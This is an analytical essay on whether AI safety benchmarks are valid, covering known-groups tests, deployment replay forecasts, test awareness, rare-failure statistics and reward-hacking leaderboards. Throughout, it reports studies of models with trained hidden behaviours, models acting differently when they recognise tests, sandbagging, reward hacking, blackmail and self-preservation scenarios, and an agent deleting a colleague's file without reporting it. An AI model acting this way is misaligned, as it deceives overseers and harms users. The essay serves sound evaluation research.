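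The quirk test shows that Bloom can detect a jump from 0% to 70%, but production models may differ much less. Bloom's published comparison of 16 models used 300 conversations per model for each behaviour, so two rates near 50% must differ by about eight points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The quirk test doesn't show whether a gap of that size comes from the behaviour itself or from something else, such as how the models react to the simulated user.

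Scores depend on which model plays the user. One quirk made a model increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. The peppy model's average score was about one point above the baseline when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about six points when other models did.

### Models trained to differ

Training a model to behave differently gives a more realistic test, because developers' models also differ mainly through training. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models.

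In an automated test with 50 scenarios per model, all 56 models showed their trained behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. The researchers used this test to check that the training had worked, so the same scores can't also serve as known-groups evidence that the test works unless something else confirms that the models changed. There is some evidence that they did, because many admitted to their behaviour before the researchers trained them not to.

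How a model acquires a behaviour also affects how easy the behaviour is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator various tools for working out what each model was hiding. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained with documents, but the tool helped much less on models trained with example conversations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a similar finding that results in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the test models. A benchmark could therefore pass a known-groups test on models trained one way and miss the same behaviour in models trained another way.

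The comparison model also needs to be chosen carefully, because even harmless extra training can weaken a model's safety. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a study in which such training raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%. The paper's own experiments compare models trained on insecure computer code with models trained on secure code, so that both groups have had extra training and only its content differs.

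*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used prompting and training to validate a multiple-choice test of misalignment. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time as a normal assistant, and 99% of the time when told to pick what a misaligned model would choose. This shows that the bad answers are easy to recognise, but a model could get both results just by understanding the questions and following instructions. More convincingly, models that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of harmful examples also scored much worse on the test.

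### Does the score stay still when it should?

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing both requirements on safety scores. They built SimpleAudit, a tool for organisations that have no suitable benchmark, such as a Norwegian public agency that needs to test models in Norwegian. They ran it on Qwen3.5 models of three sizes and on same-sized versions with their refusals removed, using eight scenarios and ten runs per combination.

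With reasonably capable models as judge and simulated user, the AUC for telling the two versions apart was between 0.89 and 1.00. But models without refusals are an easy case, and the crossed evaluation by Khan and Hadfield-Menell also placed two of its three such models near the bottom.

Gautam and colleagues then examined Petri, Anthropic's tool for exploring how models misbehave, which scores conversations on 38 dimensions. They checked whether each dimension changed when they removed a model's refusals, and whether it changed between a small model and a larger one, both with refusals intact:

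| How the dimension responded | Number of dimensions |
|---|---|
| Never or almost never registered anything | 21 |
| Registered something, but didn't clearly respond to either change | 3 |
| Responded only to the removal of refusals | 4 |
| Responded only to model size | 4 |
| Responded to both | 6 |

Only four of the 38 dimensions met both requirements, including one for cooperation with human misuse. The dimension called "concerning" separated models with and without refusals almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.99), but its scores also varied with model size.

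The dimension for unprompted bizarre behaviour is a clear example of a measure that separates models without being valid. Its scores were stable across runs and depended far more on the model under test than on the judge or simulated user. But its AUROC for telling ordinary models from those without refusals was 0.83, 0.39 and 0.54 at the three sizes (0.5 is chance), so it was separating models by something other than their tendency to refuse.

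A benchmark isn't always at fault when its safety scores change with model size, since size can affect safety itself. A cleaner test would change a model's ability without changing its safety, but that is hard. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests the reverse approach of changing a model's personality, checking that its score on a capability test such as MMLU stays the same, and seeing whether its safety score changes.

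A score can also stay the same because the test went wrong. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, edited items from five safety benchmarks to see whether scores changed only when they should. On TruthfulQA and BBQ, one of their formatting edits never reached the text the model saw during scoring, so the scores would have looked perfectly stable. A check on a different part of the software had suggested that the edit failed on less than 2% of items.

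They also point out that stability means different things on different benchmarks. A fair model should treat BBQ's social groups alike, so its behaviour shouldn't change when an edit swaps the groups. A stable score may therefore mean that the model is fair or that the benchmark is insensitive. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark reached "confirmatory" status, but two of the six required checks weren't yet in place, so this result isn't evidence for or against the benchmarks.

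Comparing two ordinary models in practice may be much harder than passing a known-groups test. Gautam and colleagues used SimpleAudit to compare Borealis, a candidate for Norwegian use, with Google's Gemma 3. At 27 billion parameters, Borealis scored 43.7 out of 100 and Gemma scored 37.6. Borealis also had fewer critical failures overall, but more of them in the language scenarios. The six-point gap is larger than the usual variation between reruns, but the known-groups test doesn't show that a gap of that size between two ordinary models reflects a difference in safety.

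### Predicting behaviour after release

Someone who chooses a model by its safety score is predicting how it will behave with real users. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues argue that consequential safety claims need evidence that scores correctly predict this behaviour, and that safety researchers have barely begun to provide it. Outside researchers can rarely gather such evidence because developers keep users' conversations private.

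OpenAI has used its own data to study the problem. In June 2026 it published the main results of a project that it had first described in 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay old conversations with a new model:

1. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying information removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
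2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. A grader model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of tools.
4. The rate of each kind becomes the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, the same grader measures the rate in real conversations.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts of the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

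They compared the forecasts with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a benchmark of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI reports results on this benchmark when it releases models. In 13 cases, the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replayed conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the benchmark did so in seven, about as many as chance would give.

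A developer that used the benchmark to predict whether a new model would misbehave more or less than the last one would often have been wrong, though thirteen cases are too few to show that the benchmark has no predictive value. A likely reason for the errors is that the prompts, like those in AutoBencher's safety search, target the weaknesses of older models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average use.

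The replay method also has weaknesses. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, with the median forecast off by a factor of 1.5. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so even a crude forecast can correlate well. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at its predecessor's rates worked about as well overall. The replay did better mainly in the 11 categories where rates had changed a lot, and was more accurate in eight of them.

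The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web search tool to do sums while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two had matched perfectly.

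The forecasts and the real rates also came from the same grader. If the grader misses a kind of deception, it will miss it both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate. The study tests whether replayed conversations predict the grader's later verdicts, which people still have to check.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They ranked five OpenAI models on each kind of misbehaviour, and the WildChat rankings had an average correlation of 0.57 with those from real use. This makes WildChat useful for outside researchers, but far from a substitute for recent private data. The errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour linked to tool use and long tasks, which people rarely asked of chatbots in 2023.

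### When a model recognises the test

All these predictions rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in use. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell the two apart. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

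A model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise think about being tested or act on it. GPT-5.2 also recognised nearly every AIME mathematics question as a test, which is no cause for concern. The model's written reasoning is better evidence of whether it thinks about being tested. In tests for scheming (secretly working against the people in charge), it mentioned that its alignment might be under test in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

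Two invented models show what this can do to a ranking. Suppose that neither ever misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested, and that both mistake 5% of real conversations for tests:

| | Misbehaves when it suspects nothing | Recognises the test | Misbehaviour in the test | Misbehaviour in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 20% | 4% | 4.75% |
| Model B | 10% | 90% | 1% | 9.5% |

The test makes B look four times as safe as A, although B misbehaves twice as often in use.

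Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' recognition of tests has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Training can also make models more likely to suspect that they are being tested. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, reports that some alignment training at least doubled the rate at which OpenAI's o3 showed awareness of being tested. In another training run, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. If safety training teaches a model to recognise tests, a better score afterwards could reflect safer behaviour, more recognition or both.

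The rate at which models mention tests is hard to interpret. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for an earlier GPT-5.5 version. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may more often have recognised a test without mentioning it. The rate rose again with GPT-6 Astra, although that model generally reveals less in its reasoning. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo concluded that this made its test results much less useful.

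OpenAI's announcement of Astra reports results from a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised limits when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, and Astra may well be much better behaved, but recognising the test could also have lowered its score. An update to the OpenAI system card says that an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on test awareness.

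Recognising a test could also make a model look less safe. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility, in its title, that a model misbehaves because it senses that researchers want to see it misbehave.

### Provoked behaviour and ordinary use

Researchers disagree about elaborate scenarios, such as one in which a model learns that a company plans to replace it and finds material it could use for blackmail. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that contrived scenarios reveal little about ordinary use. A model that blackmails someone in a story built to invite blackmail may never do so in everyday work.

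The objection is right that these scores don't show how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. In Bloom's test of self-preservation, Claude Opus 4.1 had an elicitation rate of 85%. This is not the share of ordinary tasks in which it would resist being shut down, because a model wrote the scenarios specifically to bring out that behaviour. Bloom's sabotage test goes further and explicitly tells the model being tested to carry out a harmful side task. Gupta and colleagues say they want to know whether the model can do this, not whether it is inclined to.

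The argument for contrived tests is that some behaviour is too rare and too serious to wait for. OpenAI says that its replay method can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and that adversarial tests are still needed for rare, severe failures. If a model would help build a weapon once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million would have less than a 10% chance of catching it. A contrived scenario can at least show that the behaviour is possible and what triggers it, so that developers can try to prevent it.

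The two sides are partly answering different questions. A provoked failure shows that a model will do something under certain conditions. Estimating the risk in use also requires knowing how often those conditions arise, which the scenario can't show.

It is less clear whether contrived tests rank models correctly for ordinary use. Sheahan and Carroll used a judge model to check replies to everyday conversations from WildChat for any misaligned behaviour. For 11 models from several developers, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.973 with the ranking from Petri, which uses artificial, high-stakes scenarios. This close agreement seems to count against the objection that contrived tests put models in the wrong order.

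Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. A broad tendency to behave safely may show up in both settings, or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on everyday faults, such as making things up. In the second case, the agreement would be weak evidence about high-stakes behaviour. A third possibility is that newer models simply do better on both tests. Comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's individual dimensions would help, because everyday faults should affect a score for deception or resisting oversight less than they affect the overall score.

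### What zero failures can rule out

Rare failures are hard to measure even with a perfectly realistic test. Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1000. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes that chance 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

So zero failures in 1,000 trials still allows a rate of about 3 in 1,000. If people made a million such requests a day, that would mean 3,000 failures daily. For other numbers of trials, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number:

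| Trials with no failures | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

A score of 0% therefore means little without the number of trials. The trials must also be independent. If a builder makes 1,000 items by rewording 50 scenarios, and the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, there are only 50 independent trials, and the limit is about 6 in 100.

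Comparing two models takes even more data. If one fails once in 10,000 conversations and the other twice, the expected gap reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only after about 115,000 conversations with each. Safety benchmarks typically have a few hundred or a few thousand items. They can separate models on common failures, but when failures are this rare, both models will usually have none on the benchmark.

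Williams and colleagues suggest reducing the number of trials by oversampling conversations where failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a dangerous failure can happen only in conversations about one topic, which make up 1 in 10,000 conversations. If a model passes 1,000 tests on that topic, its failure rate there is at most about 3 in 1,000, so its overall rate is at most about 3 in 10 million. Reaching the same limit with ordinary conversations would take around 10 million tests.

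This method combines a test designed to provoke a failure with data on ordinary use, but it relies on strong assumptions. The tests must resemble real conversations on the topic, the model must not behave differently when tested, and the failure must not occur outside that topic. The last assumption is the hardest to check for a new model, because new abilities may lead to failures in conversations where no earlier model could have caused harm.

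## What evidence a safety claim needs and how often it is supplied

The evidence a benchmark score provides can be enough for a modest claim but not for a bold one. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics benchmark. A high score may be taken to show that a model can solve the kind of problem found on mathematics tests, or that it can reason in general, but the second claim needs far more support. The paper recommends deciding on the claim first, then looking for the evidence that matters most to it.

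An accurate scorer is enough to show that model A refused more of a benchmark's requests than model B, but a claim that A is safer also requires a definition of "safer".

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, place that definition second among four levels of measurement: a broad background concept that people understand in different ways, an explicit definition of it, the instrument (here, the prompts and scorer), and the measurements themselves. They argue that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. If the builders of a privacy benchmark never decided whether explaining how surveillance cameras work breaches privacy, nobody can say whether a scorer is wrong to penalise the explanation.

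### Four uses of a score

The evidence also depends on what people do with the score:

| Use | Is separation needed? | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Yes, among the models under consideration | The gaps don't come from the scorer, general strictness or capability |
| Tracking one developer's progress | Only between that developer's successive versions | The score moves when safety changes and otherwise stays still |
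| Deciding on a release | No | The test would catch an unsafe model, and its results predict behaviour in use |
| Showing compliance with a rule | Only if the rule compares models | The items cover what the rule covers, and outsiders can reproduce the result |

A judge that is too harsh or too lenient with every model has little effect on their ranking, but it can change whether a model is released. Suppose a company will release a model only if it gives harmful answers to at most 1% of a certain kind of request. If a model's true rate is 0.5% but the judge also flags 1% of safe replies, the measured rate is about 1.5% and the model fails. If the judge instead misses half of all harmful replies, a model with a true rate of 1.8% measures 0.9% and passes.

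A benchmark built from a model's past failures can exaggerate later progress. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving a bad reply to each of 10,000 prompts, and its developer makes a benchmark from the roughly 1,000 prompts that drew one. The model's recorded failure rate on those prompts is 100%, but if the developer runs the same model again, it will fail only about 10% of them. Comparing a new version with the old record would therefore show a large improvement even if the new version were no safer. Running both versions afresh removes this effect, though the prompts will still target the older model's lasting weaknesses, as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts do.

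A release decision concerns one model, so it depends on whether that model is safe enough rather than on how it ranks against others. Leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that these evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. This seems a better starting point than a standard set of benchmarks, because a specific claim makes it clear what result would count against it.

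The wording of a rule determines what a compliance score has to show. If the rule only requires a developer to run a test, a record of the run is enough, even if the test is poor. Developers also have a reason to train their models for any test they must pass, so evidence of a test's validity gathered before the rule took effect may not hold afterwards.

### What official texts ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, asks that evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means roughly that a result is correct for the test conditions and doesn't come from a faulty method. External validity means the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the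 test. The chapter also asks developers to reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by deliberately underperforming.

These are the right demands for a release decision, and none of them requires a benchmark to separate models. But the Code largely lets developers decide how to meet them. One developer might validate a refusal test on models with their refusals removed and then check it against real conversations, while another might offer a paragraph of argument. The Code's effect will depend on which kind of evidence regulators accept.

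In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary. In it, NIST asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and to document how far results generalise beyond the conditions in which they developed it. NIST also asks them to evaluate whether their metrics and testing processes are effective, which is close to asking for evidence that the test itself is valid. One reason to ask for this evidence is that models can cheat on evaluations by finding and exploiting loopholes in the tasks, as NIST notes on a page about the problem. A model that does this can get a high score without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

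### What benchmark papers supply

Published benchmarks often come with little of this evidence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 specialists review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. The benchmarks cover all subjects, and 8.1% concern alignment.

| What the benchmark's paper does | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
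| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with others of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Compares it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Picks at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

About five papers in six compare models without checking whether the differences could be due to chance. This last figure is the most surprising because the check is the easiest evidence to supply. Benchmark builders can run it on results they already have, whereas validity evidence usually takes new experiments.

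The higher figures are only partly reassuring. Of the definitions that papers gave, 47.8% were contested, so only about 41% of all the papers gave a widely accepted definition. Bean and colleagues name "harmlessness" as a typical contested target of alignment benchmarks. The 53.4% with validity evidence includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

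The review classifies sampling methods but doesn't count how many papers justify their choice. In 12.3% of cases, builders took all their items from datasets that were easy to get, and in another 27.0%, they took some of their items from such datasets. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so they are a poor test of how a model copes with large numbers. A safety benchmark could mislead in the same way if it reuses prompts written to provoke an earlier generation of chatbots.

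All these shares are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only what each paper reported, so it misses the validation that other researchers sometimes do later, as several did with HarmBench.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 170 (81%) test only for risks their builders defined in advance, 33 search for new forms of known risks, and seven look beyond known risks. Only 72 of the 210 state which risks they leave out.

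They also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those include a principled reason for their severity levels.

A benchmark can sometimes reasonably test one predefined risk and mark each reply as pass or fail. This suits a check for nerve-agent instructions, because any working instructions are unacceptable. The same design gives much weaker support to a claim that one model is safer than another, because the model with fewer failures may have more serious ones.

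Yu and colleagues suggest making refusal rates more informative by multiplying the share of requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates and the public WildChat conversations. The last column here is recalculated from the other two:

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real messages | Answered, per 100,000 messages |
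|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The paper's results for the last two rows work out to about 1,150 and 120 per 100,000 messages. The first figure can't be right, because only 790 messages in 100,000 are about violence or extremism. The paper seems to have swapped the two shares of real messages in its calculation. Correcting this makes sexual content the most frequent problem instead of violence.

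The argument still holds despite the mistake. Refusal rates between 81% and 98% convert to frequencies that differ by a factor of about 800. But the method assumes that users' requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's. It also does not account for severity, so answering a request about suicide methods counts the same as writing an explicit story.

### From "cheats less here" to "is safer"

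In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) satisfies a task's checks while defeating the task's purpose. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores for 20 models, ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

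Chance can't explain a gap that wide, but it may explain the smaller ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, and Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, about the width expected from 125 independent runs, or five per scenario. If the other models' scores are equally uncertain, chance could explain both Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 and Opus 5.5's lead over Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0%. Comparing the models scenario by scenario might settle the order. For now, the scores support sorting the models into broad groups more than ranking them exactly.

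An average can also hide where the cheating happens. A score of 4% could mean that the model always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others, or that it cheats occasionally in all of them. A company whose work resembles that one scenario would want to know which, and it may be able to find out, since Faisal says that Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment.

The 25 scenarios take place in only 11 environments. Suppose those 11 were a random sample of the environments where a company might use a model, and the model never cheated in any of them. By the earlier calculation for zero failures, it could still cheat in as many as 24% of such environments (1 − 0.05^(1/11)). More repeats in the same 11 wouldn't lower that limit.

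The benchmark's definition of cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. A buyer would want to avoid such an agent whatever the reason. But if the agent failed to notice that the file was in use, it was careless, and the deletion is much weaker evidence about whether it would deceive anyone.

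Detecting the behaviour is hard too. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and judge models can be unreliable at spotting reward hacking. The benchmark therefore plants loopholes in its tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. Missed cases matter most for the models with the best scores. If a scorer caught nearly all crude cheats but only a fifth of subtle ones, a model that cheated subtly in 4% of runs would be recorded as cheating in 0.8%.

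Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This sensible protection makes the scores more useful for tracking progress, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the items for faults. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

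Capability may also explain part of the ranking. An agent that can finish a task honestly has less to gain from a shortcut, so stronger models might cheat less without being more honest. The drop from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for the newer Opus 5.5 could come from better safety training, greater ability, or both. Testing agents on scenarios that none of them can complete honestly would help to separate these explanations.

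A different test of the same behaviour would provide convergent evidence. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, and reports exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. To find out whether the two benchmarks agree, someone would have to run the same models on both. Low rates on ordinary tasks may also not carry over to other work. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all of them cheated and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

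Rates can also change when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if they had seen one accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that plans to use teams of agents therefore can't rely on a rate measured with one agent at a time.

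Even a perfect measure of cheating would cover only one part of safety. Google's models did best on the tracker's test of indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives break rates of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Yet Faisal reports that Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, much more often than the leading models. A buyer whose agents read email from strangers might reasonably choose a model that cheats more often but is harder to hijack.

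The boldest inference is that a model that cheats in small ways will also engage in serious misconduct. Cawley (2026) makes it in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Faisal cites some support for it in research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. That is evidence that training a model to cheat can make it worse in other ways, but it doesn't show that a model with a 4% cheating rate is more dangerous than one with a 1% rate, particularly if the second model is better at recognising tests.

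Records of real work could provide a more direct check. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research group Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success each occurred in around 2% of sessions. A collection that size, split equally among ten models, would give each 860 sessions, enough to distinguish a model that shows one of these behaviors in 1% of sessions from one that shows it in 3%. Researchers could then see whether the models that cheat least on Gray Swan's scenarios also mislead their users least. They would have to compare sessions with similar tasks, because people give different models different work.
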